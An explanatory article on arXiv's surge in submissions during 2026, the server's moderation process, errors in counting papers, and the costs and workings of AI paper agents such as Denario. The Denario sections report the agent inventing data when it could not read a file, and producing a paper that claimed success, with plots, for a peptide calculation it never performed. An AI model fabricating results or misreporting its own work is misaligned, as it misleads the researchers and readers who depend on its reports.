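# Record arXiv submissions and the spread of AI agents that write papers

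## What is arXiv, and how does a paper get onto it?

In March 2026, arXiv, the largest online server for research papers that have not yet gone through peer review, received more than 30,000 new papers, according to Physics Today (2026). That was a record at the time. Press reports in April linked part of the surge to AI agents that could reportedly write a paper in 30 minutes for about $4. Monthly totals have risen further since, to 40,363 in September (Kat Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv blog, 2026) and 42,152 in October (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

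arXiv is pronounced "archive" because the X stands for the Greek letter chi. It is free for authors and readers, and it holds more than three million articles in eight fields: physics, mathematics, statistics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering and systems science, and the quantitative branches of biology and finance. It mainly hosts preprints, which are research papers that their authors make public before peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other specialists to read a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. arXiv also takes papers that a journal has already accepted.

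### From an email list to a nonprofit

Physicists used to mail paper copies of their unpublished manuscripts to laboratory libraries around the world. In 1989 Joanne Cohn, a string theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, began emailing manuscripts to a few dozen colleagues. Paul Ginsparg, a theoretical physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggested that she automate the list. She told him to try it himself, and in 1991 he set up what became arXiv on a computer under his desk. A web version followed two years later. Alex Kohls, who heads the scientific information service at the particle physics laboratory CERN, told Scientific American in early 2022 that within a couple of years more or less every article in particle physics went to arXiv first. Other branches of physics followed, then mathematics and computer science.

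Much of arXiv's appeal is speed. Authors often wait half a year or more for a journal, while a paper typically appears on arXiv within a day. When several groups are chasing the same result, a few days can decide who announces it first. Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a telescope detecting something on a Friday, papers about it appearing by Monday, and rebuttals by Tuesday. Physicists have a saying that what is not on arXiv does not exist. Research by Lanu Kim, of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, found that people whose arXiv papers attract many citations increasingly skip journal publication.

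A paper on arXiv can help a career considerably before any referee has read it, and some people post papers more to fill out their CVs than to be read. Ginsparg told Ranjit Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work, that part of the recent influx is padding: surveys without content and clusters of papers that cite one another to inflate their authors' metrics.

Ginsparg took arXiv with him to Cornell University when he became a professor there in 2001, and Cornell ran it for the next 25 years. By the end, arXiv had nearly 30 staff. In the 2025 fiscal year it spent about $6.7 million and ran a deficit of $297,000, which Cornell Tech, the university's New York City campus, had to cover. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, told Physics Today that the campus would not have the money to keep doing so. He also said that some organizations, especially in Europe and Asia,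 would rather give to arXiv directly than to Cornell.

arXiv became an independent nonprofit on July 1, 2026. The new body, arXiv, Inc., is a tax-exempt Delaware corporation with two founding members, Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a longtime funder. They appointed the first board of eight directors and keep their role for up to five years. Penelope Lewis became the first chief executive in August. In September Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million from Simons Foundation International, XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment, to last three to five years and to pay for, among other things, work on managing AI-generated content. Spread evenly, that makes between $3.4 million and $5.7 million a year, less than arXiv already spent in 2025, so it still needs its membership fees and other donors. Ivan Oransky, an adviser at the Simons Foundation, said in May that arXiv had raised enough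 for all its anticipated needs in the first three years. He said so before the monthly count passed 40,000.

### The path of a submission

Suppose a doctoral student has finished a first paper, on neutron stars, with two colleagues. The student registers an arXiv account and uses it to send in the paper, which makes the student the submitter. Under the *Submission Guidelines*, authors are expected to submit their own papers, and a third party may do so only under limited conditions.

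A newcomer next needs an endorsement, which is an established author's confirmation that the newcomer may post in a given field. An endorser must have written a certain number of papers in that field, submitted between three months and five years ago. The newcomer sends a six-character code to a willing endorser, usually a thesis adviser or someone else in the department, who enters it on a form and votes for or against. arXiv does not ask endorsers to read the paper in detail, but they should know the newcomer or look at the manuscript, and they should refuse anyone unfamiliar with the field's basic facts. For years a university email address was usually enough to skip this step, but Jones (2026) reports that since January 21 first-time posters must find an endorser in their own field.

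The student then uploads the files. arXiv prefers LaTeX, the typesetting language most physicists and mathematicians use. Its software identifies the main file, compiles the paper into a PDF and displays a log of any errors. Small mistakes can stop a paper here, such as a capital letter in a figure's file name that is lowercase in the text. arXiv also refuses scanned pages and papers with missing figures. These checks cover only the paper's form, so they don't detect invented data.

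The student also enters a title and an abstract, grants arXiv an irrevocable license to distribute the work, and picks one of about 150 subject categories, such as cs.AI (artificial intelligence) or hep-th (theoretical high-energy physics). If the student submits the paper before 14:00 US Eastern time on a weekday, it generally goes online at 20:00.

Before a paper goes online, a moderator looks at it. arXiv has hundreds of moderators, all volunteers with the highest degree in their field. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, puts a typical day's work at about 10 papers in about 10 minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online.

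The moderator may move the paper to another category if they think it belongs there. This can matter a lot to authors, since some fields have a "general" category where weak papers tend to collect and which many specialists do not take seriously. The moderator may also put the paper on hold. Some holds have technical causes, and *Why is my submission on Hold?*, a help page for authors, mentions broken references, text that a computer cannot read, and leftover line numbers. Other holds mean that the moderators have not yet decided, and these can last days or weeks.

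Finally, arXiv can reject the paper for reasons that include plagiarism, a lack of originality or significance, and being the wrong kind of document, such as a course project or a research proposal. In early 2022, about 6 percent of submissions went on hold and about 2 percent were rejected, according to Scientific American. The rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023, according to Ginsparg's figures. An author may appeal and, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*, should provide a rationale and a detailed description of the research. In some cases, arXiv will consider an appeal only after a conventional journal has accepted the paper.

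Once arXiv announces a paper, it becomes part of the permanent record. The authors can correct it by posting a replacement, a revised version that sits alongside the original. Replacements do not count as submissions, which are new papers sent to arXiv. Since October 2026, arXiv's rate limit has allowed each person, including our student, to send at most two papers a month.

### Why moderation is not peer review

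Moderators cannot check a proof or rerun an analysis in a minute per paper, and arXiv does not claim that they do. Ginsparg calls their work "the one-look approximation to peer review". Their standard is much lower than a journal's, and they lean toward accepting papers because he expects other scientists to find the errors later.

Ginsparg told Singh that a quick look is useful because the moderator is judging the author as well as the paper. He calls the process "career review". An experienced moderator in a close-knit field knows many of the authors, the standard methods and the recurring arguments, and can quickly tell whether a writer knows them too. A paper claiming that Einstein was wrong could in principle be right, but it fails the quick look because its author shows no sign of understanding why the claim is so improbable, or of having read the people who have already dealt with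 it.

This works less well for people whose work or background the moderators do not recognize, and critics were complaining about that long before chatbots. In 2017 arXiv rejected a paper by Deepak Vaid, a physicist at India's National Institute of Technology Karnataka, over the "highly dramatic" tone of its introduction. When he asked how to fix it, arXiv replied that moderators do not explain their decisions. In August 2021 arXiv also turned down a paper by Chao-Yang Lu and Jian-Wei Pan, two of China's best-known quantum physicists, and an outside theorist who examined it could not see why. Vaid wants arXiv to relax its standards and leave judgment to readers. Sigurdsson replies that the server becomes useless if the ratio of good papers to noise gets bad enough. These cases show that the quick look leads to mistakes, some of them embarrassing, but a handful of anecdotes is not enough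 to estimate how often.

Both men were arguing about a filter that could at least recognize an outsider, because writing like a specialist used to take years of training. Competent prose was therefore decent evidence of a competent author. Software that writes fluent prose on request removes that evidence. Ginsparg describes papers whose abstract and individual paragraphs look reasonable, but whose argument has enormous gaps that a reader finds only by following the logic. Some make grand claims at the start and never return to them. He suspects that good prose could even become a warning sign.

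Other preprint servers have had the same problem. engrXiv (2025), a server for engineering, compared such papers to AI-generated pictures of people with six fingers on each hand, and wrote that it was declining roughly half of what it received. That proportion can't be applied to arXiv, because the two servers have different moderators and standards, but any moderator who relies on a casual glance faces the same difficulty.

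### Three uses of AI in a paper

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text and code, and current chatbots and agents are built on LLMs. Researchers use LLMs in very different ways, and much of the dispute over AI on arXiv comes from treating these uses as the same.

The mildest use of an LLM is to correct the grammar or smooth the English after the authors have done the study and written it up. This can help scientists who are not writing in their first language, and Singh counts it as benign.

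An LLM can also help with the research itself, by writing analysis code, searching the literature or suggesting a step in a proof, while a person decides what to do and checks the results. Boboris writes that such tools are helping to drive the rise in submissions because they make parts of research faster and easier. arXiv permits them but asks authors to report any significant use, forbids listing an AI as an author, and holds every author fully responsible for everything in the paper, however it was produced.

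A paper agent is an AI system that takes a study from idea to finished manuscript with little or no human help. An ordinary chatbot can already produce something that looks like such a manuscript. Ginsparg watched his son ask one how to publicize a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it supplied an abstract, a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv, including advice to register with an institutional email address. There was no theory, and the chatbot had done no research. A paper agent is supposed to run experiments or analyze data before it writes.

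These kinds of AI use are hard to tell apart in practice. Singh suggests a workable test, which is whether the authors could defend every step of the argument themselves, but nobody can apply it just by reading the finished text. Programs that try to detect AI writing look at the wording, and they may find much the same traces in a careful physicist's paper whose English an LLM has tidied as in a paper no human has read. They also wrongly flag some human-written texts as AI-written, and the share they flag is called the false-positive rate. A figure for "AI use" on arXiv therefore means little unless readers know which use it counts.

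"AI slop" is a pejorative term for low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. A paper agent could in principle write a sound paper, and a person using a chatbot can produce slop in large quantities. The clearest signs of slop are errors that any author who had read the manuscript would have removed. CERN Courier (2026) gives two examples that can now bring a year's suspension from arXiv: a hallucinated reference, which is an LLM's citation of a work that does not exist, and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers.

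## How many papers does arXiv receive, and how fast is the number growing?

In September and October 2026, arXiv received about 1,350 papers a day, weekends included, up from about 330 a day ten years earlier. Boboris gives the September figures for 2016, 2024 and 2026 from arXiv's records, and the October total comes from an analysis in Times Higher Education.

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
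| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| March 2026 | more than 30,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

arXiv also publishes a running total, which stood at 2,980,812 on March 12, 2026, according to *Monthly Submissions* (2026). At that month's pace, arXiv passed three million around the end of March. The first three million papers took almost 35 years. At October's rate, the next million would take about two.

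The running total leaves out 156 deleted articles and 2,431 that arXiv took over from elsewhere. Adding back the 2,431 gives exactly the number of articles that readers can open, 2,983,243. So the total seems to contain no rejected papers, even though arXiv labels it "submissions". If arXiv compiles its monthly figures the same way, they understate how many papers people submit, and the gap widens as the rejection rate rises.

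### Growth since 2016

Monthly submissions slightly more than doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, growing about 10 percent a year. They then almost doubled again in two years, growing about 40 percent a year.

Most of that second doubling came in its second year. Submissions were about 26 percent higher in September 2025 than in September 2024, and about 55 percent higher in September 2026 than in September 2025. The figure of 26,000 for September 2025 is approximate, but growth was faster in the second year as long as the true number is below about 28,800.

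The yearly totals also show that growth sped up before 2026. According to Open Data Pages, a site that republishes public statistics, yearly submissions to arXiv rose from about 105,000 in 2015 to about 244,000 in 2024, again an average of about 10 percent a year. Submissions grew 11 percent in 2019 but only about 2 percent in 2021, probably because of the pandemic. In 2024 they grew by more than 34,000, or about 16 percent, the largest yearly increase up to then. arXiv received close to 700 papers a day that year, nearly twice as many as in its entire first year.

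Comparisons between neighboring months need more care because arXiv has busy and quiet seasons, and October is usually busy. October 2023 set a record at the time with 20,710 papers, and September 2024 still fell slightly short of it. Submissions rose from September to October by 7 percent in computer science in 2025 and by 8 percent in mathematics in 2024. Across all of arXiv, October 2026 was 4 percent above September, so its record is no more than we would expect for the season. October 2026 was also the first month of the new rate limit.

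Submissions in the same fields usually fall from October to November. They fell 17 percent in computer science in 2025 and 10 percent in mathematics in 2024. A similar drop this year would put November 2026 at around 35,000 to 38,000 submissions, sharply below October but still far above any month of 2025.

### The forecast of 300,000 papers in 2026

One forecast was that arXiv would receive more than 300,000 papers in 2026. A total of 300,000 would average 25,000 a month, fewer than arXiv received in March. In 2025 it received about 282,000, according to an unofficial count. If that is right, 300,000 would mean growth of only 6 percent, much slower than in either of the two previous years.

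arXiv will almost certainly beat the forecast by a wide margin. September and October add up to 82,515 papers, and March adds at least 30,000. To keep the year under 300,000, the other nine months would have to average less than 20,900, and the average month in 2025 was already about 23,500.

As a rough estimate, arXiv received about 310,000 papers in the first ten months of 2026. This assumes that January and February each matched the average month of 2025, and that April through August averaged 30,000, about the same as March. If November and December each bring around 40,000 more, the year would end near 390,000, almost 40 percent above 2025. The estimate depends most on the assumption for April through August, where an error of 3,000 a month would change the total by 15,000.

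### Which fields are growing?

Computer science is by far the largest field on arXiv. It received 60,989 papers in 2021, about a third of the total. The computer science page of arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 papers, which is close to half of that year's total. The field received 13,732 papers in October 2025 alone, more than all of arXiv received in September 2016.

If the unofficial 2025 total is about right, computer science accounts for roughly three-quarters of arXiv's growth between 2021 and 2025. The other fields combined grew by less than 5 percent a year.

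These figures leave out cross-lists, papers that belong mainly to one field but also appear in another's listings. Including them in a total across fields would count many papers twice. Computer science had 15,395 cross-lists in 2025, but they make up a much larger share of the listings in smaller fields. In January 2026, statistics had 649 papers of its own and 346 cross-lists.

The table shows growth in several fields over the periods with comparable counts. Because the periods differ, it shows roughly how fast each field is growing but is not a ranking.

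| Field | Period | Papers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | September 2024 to September 2026 | more than sixfold | at least 145% |
| All computer science | 2021 to 2025 | 60,989 to 136,823 | 22% |
| Statistics | first quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2026 | 1,697 to 2,380 | 18% |
| Astrophysics | 2024 to 2025 | 16,333 to 18,660 | 14% |
| Mathematics | 2021 to 2024 | 35,531 to 43,442 | 7% |
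| Condensed matter physics | 2021 to early 2026, monthly average | 1,346 to 1,502 | about 2% |

The astrophysics figures come from *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025*, a post on the blog telescoper. They show that growth has clearly sped up from only about 4 percent a year between 2021 and 2024. The mathematics total is from that field's page in *Article statistics for 2024*. Condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, has barely grown. Its page in *Article statistics for 2026* lists 1,520 papers for January and 1,484 for February, only about 12 percent above the monthly average five years earlier.

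The measured growth in statistics papers depends heavily on which month is compared. According to the field's pages in *Article statistics for 2024* and *Article statistics for 2026* (2026), it received 19 percent more papers in January 2026 than in January 2024, 28 percent more in February, and 77 percent more in March. This could be the start of a surge, but it could also be noise, because the field receives well under a thousand papers in most months.

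Prachee Avasthi (2026), who opposes the rate limit, writes that cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years "while other categories doubled". Taken together, the other categories can't quite have doubled, because arXiv as a whole, including cs.AI, grew by slightly less than a factor of two. For example, if cs.AI received 1,000 of the 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 6,000 of the 40,363 in September 2026, the rest of arXiv still grew by about 76 percent.

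Some of the rise in cs.AI may also come from authors changing where they file their papers. Artificial intelligence overlaps heavily with machine learning, which has its own category, and many papers could go in either. In a post titled *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, an economist who blogs as paulgp found that the machine learning category grew by 18 percent a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. It would be odd for research on AI to grow sixfold while research on machine learning kept growing at the same rate. A change in filing would help explain the difference, though nobody seems to have tested this.

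paulgp did find some acceleration elsewhere. Growth in economics on arXiv rose from 14 to 19 percent a year, and in statistics from 9 to 14 percent. He found a similar change at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organization whose working papers only its own affiliates can post. Growth there went from 5 to 9 percent a year. Since few new people can join that series, the change must come mostly from established researchers writing more. SSRN, the main server for economics and finance papers, went from about 5 to about 10 percent, but he pieced that figure together from a handful of archived web pages and considers it his weakest evidence.

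He concludes that growth sped up far less than it would have in a true deluge. That seems right for the fields he looked at, but it doesn't contradict arXiv's totals, because economics and statistics are small parts of arXiv and a two-year average dilutes any jump in only the last few months.

### The false surge in hep-th

In February 2026, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, reported what seemed to be a dramatic rise in submissions to hep-th, arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics (*Looks Like it is Happening…*, 2026). He had been wondering when AI agents would begin to flood the field with mediocre papers. He used arXiv's advanced search to count papers from the same periods in different years. The December count rose from 780 in 2024 to 1,192 in 2025, and the increase looked even more extreme in the first weeks of 2026. He wrote that submissions had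 nearly doubled from the stable numbers of earlier years.

Kevin Zhou commented that hep-ph, the neighboring category for particle physics closer to experiment, had also grown, from 667 papers to 1,007 in a year. He said he had not noticed any increase until Woit pointed it out.

Another commenter, Jerry Ling, spotted the mistake. By default, arXiv's search dates each paper by its most recent version, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 counts as a December 2025 paper. When Woit reran his searches by original submission date, most of the rise disappeared.

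| Period | Counted by latest version | Counted by original submission |
|---|---|---|
| December, 2024 to 2025 | 780 to 1,192 (+53%) | 815 to 855 (+5%) |
| January, 2025 to 2026 | 659 to 1,137 (+73%) | 544 to 617 (+13%) |
| First half of February, 2025 to 2026 | 333 to 581 (+74%) | 276 to 311 (+13%) |

The physicist Philip Chang checked this independently in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repeat Woit's searches, and it reproduced Woit's numbers almost exactly. When he had it use the original submission date instead, the doubling largely disappeared. With about two more prompts, he extended the analysis back to 2018 and to three other categories, including cs.AI. The whole job took about 10 minutes.

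Counting papers by latest version still showed a large spike in recent months in every category. The AI-written analysis treated the spike as real and suggested that authors might be using AI tools to revise their papers. Andrew Fowlie (2026), a physicist with an interest in statistics, doubted this and wrote a short simulation to test whether the spike could appear without any change in authors' behavior.

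In his simulation, authors submit about 250 papers every month for five years, and each paper gets one replacement about six months later. Counting papers by the date of their latest version puts about 500 in the final month, twice the true number of new papers. About 250 are older papers whose replacements have just arrived, and the other 250 are new papers, almost none of which have been replaced yet. Six months later, most of those new papers will have moved to a later date, and the spike will have moved with them. A search run at any time will therefore seem to show a surge that has just begun.

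The simulation is deliberately crude. Many real papers never get a replacement and others get several, which may be why the false rise in hep-th was somewhat less than a doubling. The simulation shows that the spike can be explained without AI, but it can't rule out that authors are also revising more often. One commenter on Woit's post noted that arXiv had recently begun listing hep-th replacements with their full abstracts, which gives authors a reason to post them. Fowlie thinks the data almost certainly include some real growth, if only because there are more academics than there used to be.

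paulgp warns of the same error in his work on economics, so it is probably a common one. It is also easy to miss, because it always produces the result that people worried about a recent surge expect to find.

### What survived the correction

Submissions were still up about 13 percent in January and early February 2026. Woit called this a "2-3 sigma signal", meaning the increase was two to three times the size of the typical random variation. If papers arrived at random at a steady rate, a difference that large would turn up in roughly one in a hundred comparisons. The 5 percent rise in December was well within the range of random variation. Woit wrote that if the effect was real, it should be unmistakable by the end of the year.

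In an August 2026 post, *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit counted hep-th submissions for the previous three months, excluding cross-lists, and found them about a third higher than in earlier years. He later added that submissions in August 2026 were 49 percent higher than in August 2025. A commenter pointed to another analysis that dated the start of the increase to between April and May.

The date error does not explain these later figures, because Woit had already learned to count papers by original submission date. The figures may undercount what people send in. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder commented on his February post that quick rejections probably increase along with submissions, so public counts show only part of the change. She also warned that arXiv's endorsement and moderation rules have changed so much that its statistics are now hard to interpret.

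Still, a rise of 49 percent is remarkable for hep-th, which had hardly been growing. By original submission date, the category received 800 papers in December 2022 and 855 in December 2025, an increase of 7 percent in three years. Computer science has been growing quickly for more than a decade, so another busy year there is no surprise.

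## How does an AI agent write a paper for about $4?

The $4 and 30-minute figures come from Denario, a free, open-source paper agent. Its developers described it in a paper dated October 30, 2025, five months before arXiv's record March. VentureBeat reported both figures within days in *Meet Denario, the AI research assistant* (Nunez, 2025). In April 2026, press reports connected them with the surge on arXiv.

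According to the Simons Foundation's *Meet Denario*, Denario's leaders are Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro, an astrophysicist at the Flatiron Institute in New York, Boris Bolliet of the University of Cambridge and Pablo Villanueva Domingo of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. The Flatiron Institute is part of the Simons Foundation, so the foundation backs both arXiv and the system that reporters linked to arXiv's surge in papers.

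Denario's developers judged its papers to be about what a good undergraduate or early graduate student could produce in weeks or a few months. They say Denario took roughly 30 minutes and $4 per paper on average, and they call the result a draft rather than something ready to publish. The $4 is what OpenAI, Google and other companies charge for using their models.

### From a dataset to a draft

Denario divides the work among many agents, each an LLM with its own instructions and a narrow job. They pass their results along as text files. A user can step in between any two stages or let the whole sequence run. One of the developers' examples, about asteroids, shows how a full run works.

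The user starts by describing the data. For the asteroids, the user listed a dozen files with the diameter, orbit, surface type and other properties of more than 35,000 objects, then asked for an interesting project for a PhD thesis, with state-of-the-art methods and lots of plots, and told the system not to create dummy data. The quality of the paper depends heavily on this description. If it doesn't explain what the columns mean, Denario's code will probably misread them, and users often have to revise the description and start again.

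An agent named idea_maker then proposes a project, and another, idea_hater, looks for weaknesses in it. In the quick version, they improve a single idea over three rounds. In the thorough version, idea_maker proposes five ideas, keeps the best two after criticism, and after another round picks one and summarizes it in a title and five sentences.

An agent then checks the literature by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. It uses the titles and abstracts to classify the idea as new or already done, or to decide on another search. If repeated searches turn up nothing relevant, it classifies the idea as new. This is a weak test, since badly chosen search terms can also turn up nothing relevant. The developers want a person to judge whether the idea is new, so they don't pass the agent's verdict to the later stages. If nobody is watching, Denario will write up a project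 even when its search has found the same study.

Another agent writes a plan of about 500 words, in the style of a senior researcher instructing an assistant. The plan goes to CMBAgent, a separate system that does the analysis. Members of the team first developed CMBAgent for cosmology. A planner breaks the work into three to eight steps. A second agent criticizes the plan, normally only once, because the developers found that more rounds made plans too complicated.

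An "engineer" agent then writes Python code for each step and runs it. If the code crashes, the engineer tries again, and if a software package is missing, another agent installs it. After a set number of failures, the session stops. Otherwise, a "researcher" agent finishes by writing a results report of about 2,000 words. The researcher cannot open the data files, so it works only from what the engineer's code printed on the screen.

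CMBAgent follows its plan to the end, even when an early result is surprising. Its developers acknowledge that research does not work like this, and they want a later version to reconsider the plan after each step.

A chain of agents then turns the idea, the plan, the results report and the plots into a LaTeX manuscript, one section at a time. One agent looks at the plots and writes captions. Another inserts the plots into the text in batches of seven, because LLMs tended to leave some out when given more. If the user wants references, the system sends the text to Perplexity, an AI search service, which suggests papers. A script then fetches their details from arXiv. That should prevent most hallucinated references, though a real paper can still be the wrong one to cite. The developers say an expert can easily recognize a Denario paper from its citations alone.

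Finally, a reviewer agent receives the manuscript as page images, lists its strengths and flaws, and scores it from 0 to 9 to help people sort the drafts. Denario does not automatically fix the flaws the reviewer lists.

The asteroid run produced a paper on how size and composition vary across the main belt. Its central result, which astronomers have known for decades, was that stony asteroids dominate the inner part and darker, carbon-rich ones the outer part. The analysis also recovered known asteroid families, and the developers praise the paper as an accessible, up-to-date reference.

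Their prices for the separate stages roughly explain the total:

| Stage | Quick version | Thorough version |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 15 seconds, almost free | 4 minutes, about $1 |
| Method plan | 15 seconds, almost free | 4 minutes, about $0.50 |
| Analysis (one version only) | 30 minutes, about $2 | 30 minutes, about $2 |

The thorough versions cost about $3.50 and take 38 minutes before any agent starts to write the draft. That leaves about 50 cents of the $4 for the literature check, the manuscript and the review. The often-quoted 30 minutes is therefore slightly too low. It covers roughly the analysis alone, and only a simple analysis of less than a gigabyte of data on a personal computer. The quick versions save about $1.50 and almost eight minutes.

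### Invented data and a missing solver

Denario's developers acknowledge that when it could not read a dataset, it sometimes made one up and carried on. To prevent this, they added the line in the prompt that forbids dummy data. This probably makes invention rarer, but the user still has to check that the numbers in the paper came from the real files.

In the worst case, Denario had to generate three-dimensional structures of cyclic peptides, which are ring-shaped chains of amino acids. This problem has well-established solutions, but Denario's code kept producing structures with serious geometric flaws, and more detailed instructions did not help. After several attempts, it produced a paper that reported success and included plots of the results. The developers could not find the structures. The code lacked the numerical solver that the method needed, and the paper described this solver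 only vaguely.

Denario's design makes this kind of failure possible. The agents that write the manuscript receive the idea, the plan, the results report and the plots, but not the code, so they can't tell if the report claims more than the code did. The reviewer agent has even less information because it receives only the finished pages. The developers think the writing agent probably relied on information about the problem already in the LLM instead of on the calculations. They saw this kind of fabrication only once, but they exhaustively checked only some of the papers, so there may have been other cases.

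Denario also did badly in pure mathematics, but in a different way. The developers asked it about simplicial complexes, which are shapes built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The question was whether every such shape can describe which balls overlap in some collection of equal-sized balls. The five papers they generated had abstracts and phrases such as "main theorem", but no formal statements or proofs. One introduced a new condition that was either trivially true or trivially false, depending on the reading. The LLMs behind these papers date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far better at mathematics, so the test is a poor guide to what a paper agent could do with such a question today.

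A test in materials science shows how much the user contributes. The data came from 91 simulations of water between sheets of graphene with various chemical groups attached. Researchers tried ten prompts, from a short general question to a long list of instructions, and scored the results from 0 to 3. Two of the ten runs failed completely. The other eight averaged a perfect 3 for recognizing the problem, but only 1.37 for scientific insight and 1 for new ideas. Some seemed to draw on memorized information instead of the data. Many missed the main finding of the published study, that the type of chemical group matters most and its amount only strengthens the effect.

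The longest prompt led to a much better paper, but it also specified which plots to make, which comparisons to run and what to name the files. The researchers' own program had already calculated the main quantities for all 91 simulations. A person had therefore designed the study and done a good part of it, and Denario was carrying out the rest.

Denario can also repeat a user's mistake without flagging it. In a study of the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the description of the data contradicted itself. One sentence implied that the solutions differed in their starting conditions, and another that they differed in viscosity. The second was right, but Denario's paper used the first throughout. A student would probably have asked about the contradiction. The developers blame their own prompt and see some robustness in how the system followed it.

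### One useful draft in ten

The team has run Denario from start to finish hundreds of times, on data from 12 disciplines, according to the Simons Foundation. Experts judged most of the output unsuitable, and Villaescusa-Navarro admits that most of it is not worth pursuing. About 10 percent raised an intriguing question or finding, which is a much lower bar than being a publishable paper. The University of Cambridge gives the same proportion in nearly the same words, so it is probably repeating the estimate.

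The developers' own paper gives a more favorable impression, but the developers chose which example papers to show, and the experts who scored them belonged to the team. On a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 for a normal paper, only three scored below average, and some received an 8 or a 9. One in ten is a better guide to what a user should expect from a run.

Matching arXiv's whole intake in March would have taken 30,000 drafts, which would cost $120,000 at $4 each. That is less than 2 percent of what arXiv spent in its 2025 fiscal year. At 30 minutes per draft, about 20 personal computers running day and night could have produced them within the month. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the cost would not have been much of an obstacle.

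If one draft in ten is worth pursuing, a scientist pays $40 in model fees for each useful draft, and an expert has to look at all ten to find it. If the expert costs $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes per draft, the reading costs $200, five times as much as the fees.

The surviving draft still needs checking. For one astrophysics paper, the team had an expert reproduce the results with new code, written without seeing Denario's, and the numbers were very similar. If a check like that takes two working days, it adds $960 and brings the cost of the useful draft to $1,200, about 3 percent of which is for the AI. The hourly rate and working times are guesses, but model fees would be a small part of the total under most reasonable assumptions. Someone who only wants to add a paper to their CV can skip the reading and checking and pay only the $4 in model fees.

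### What else the price leaves out

The $4 does not include the cost of the data. Denario works with whatever the user supplies, and other people worked for a long time to produce the asteroid catalogs and graphene simulations. The $4 also excludes the cost of the computer, which is small for analyzing a small spreadsheet but large for a study that trains large models.

The $4 figure also leaves out failed and repeated runs. One of Denario's better papers used 1,000 catalogs of simulated galaxies to study how the mass of a galaxy's central black hole relates to the mass of its stars. The first description of the data was not detailed enough, so the developers ran CMBAgent once to reorganize the files, which covered about 720,000 galaxies, and again to write a better description. Denario then produced a paper with some interesting trends, but the developers found its methods too simple. They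 asked for more sophisticated ones and reran the method plan, analysis and writing.

The second version showed that the relationship depends most on exploding stars in small galaxies and on the energy released by the black holes in massive ones. As far as the developers know, nobody had found this in these data before. The result was probably still cheap, but it took two analyses, two rounds of preparation and people who could tell that the first version was not good enough.

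Adding references costs money, so the developers tend to add them only to papers that human experts have already selected.

### What other paper agents cost

Stated prices range from under $1 to $15 per paper. AI Briefs' *$15 Per Paper, Healthcare Agents Cap at 28%* (2026), a news digest from May, describes a survey of research up to April 2026. The survey puts the cost of a full paper at $15 and finds that leading LLMs still fabricate results and miss errors.

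*The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced one of the first paper agents, had already given a cost of less than $15 per paper in August 2024. The survey may be repeating that number, so it doesn't necessarily mean that prices rose after Denario. The two systems also do different work, since The AI Scientist runs its own machine learning experiments, while Denario usually analyzes data that the user already has. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) has since presented The AI Scientist as a system that covers the whole process from conception to publication.

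The Denario team has since produced papers for less than $4. *The Parallel Science Project* (2026), dated April 9 and credited to "Claude and the Denario Core Team", describes groups of agents whose papers cost from less than $1 to a few dollars each. The agents use an extended version of Denario that can evaluate its results and repeat the analysis, which the original could not do by itself. The choice of model may explain part of the low price. Of the 12 AI "scientists" in one group, nine run on MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax, and only two on Anthropic's more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6.

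Those 12 agents share a workstation with 96 processor cores, 512 gigabytes of memory and two high-end graphics cards. Human supervisors follow their work on Slack and approve each step before the next begins. A few dollars per paper can hardly cover the workstation or the supervisors' time. A second group runs without supervision, which saves labor but removes the people who might notice a missing solver.

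A user may not need a specialized system. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel writes that he gave an ordinary coding agent a few starting papers and a generic outline of the research process. After a few hours on a GPU node, a server with powerful graphics processors, it had produced a plausible conference submission. Restricting access to Denario or any other specialized system would therefore do little to stop people from producing papers with AI agents. Renting a GPU node for a few hours would normally cost well over $4, so in machine learning the computing can easily cost more than generating the text.

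### Which studies suit a paper agent?

The best candidates are small studies of well-documented data that standard software can analyze in under an hour. The galaxy paper is a good example because the simulations already existed, the question was specific, and a graduate student in the field would know the methods. It also helps if the answer is easy to check. Denario saves its code and plots along with the manuscript, so readers can rerun the analysis.

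*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that relied on this kind of checking. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could test the results by running code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 found errors in their own claims and corrected them openly before they published, often within hours. Overall, the agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

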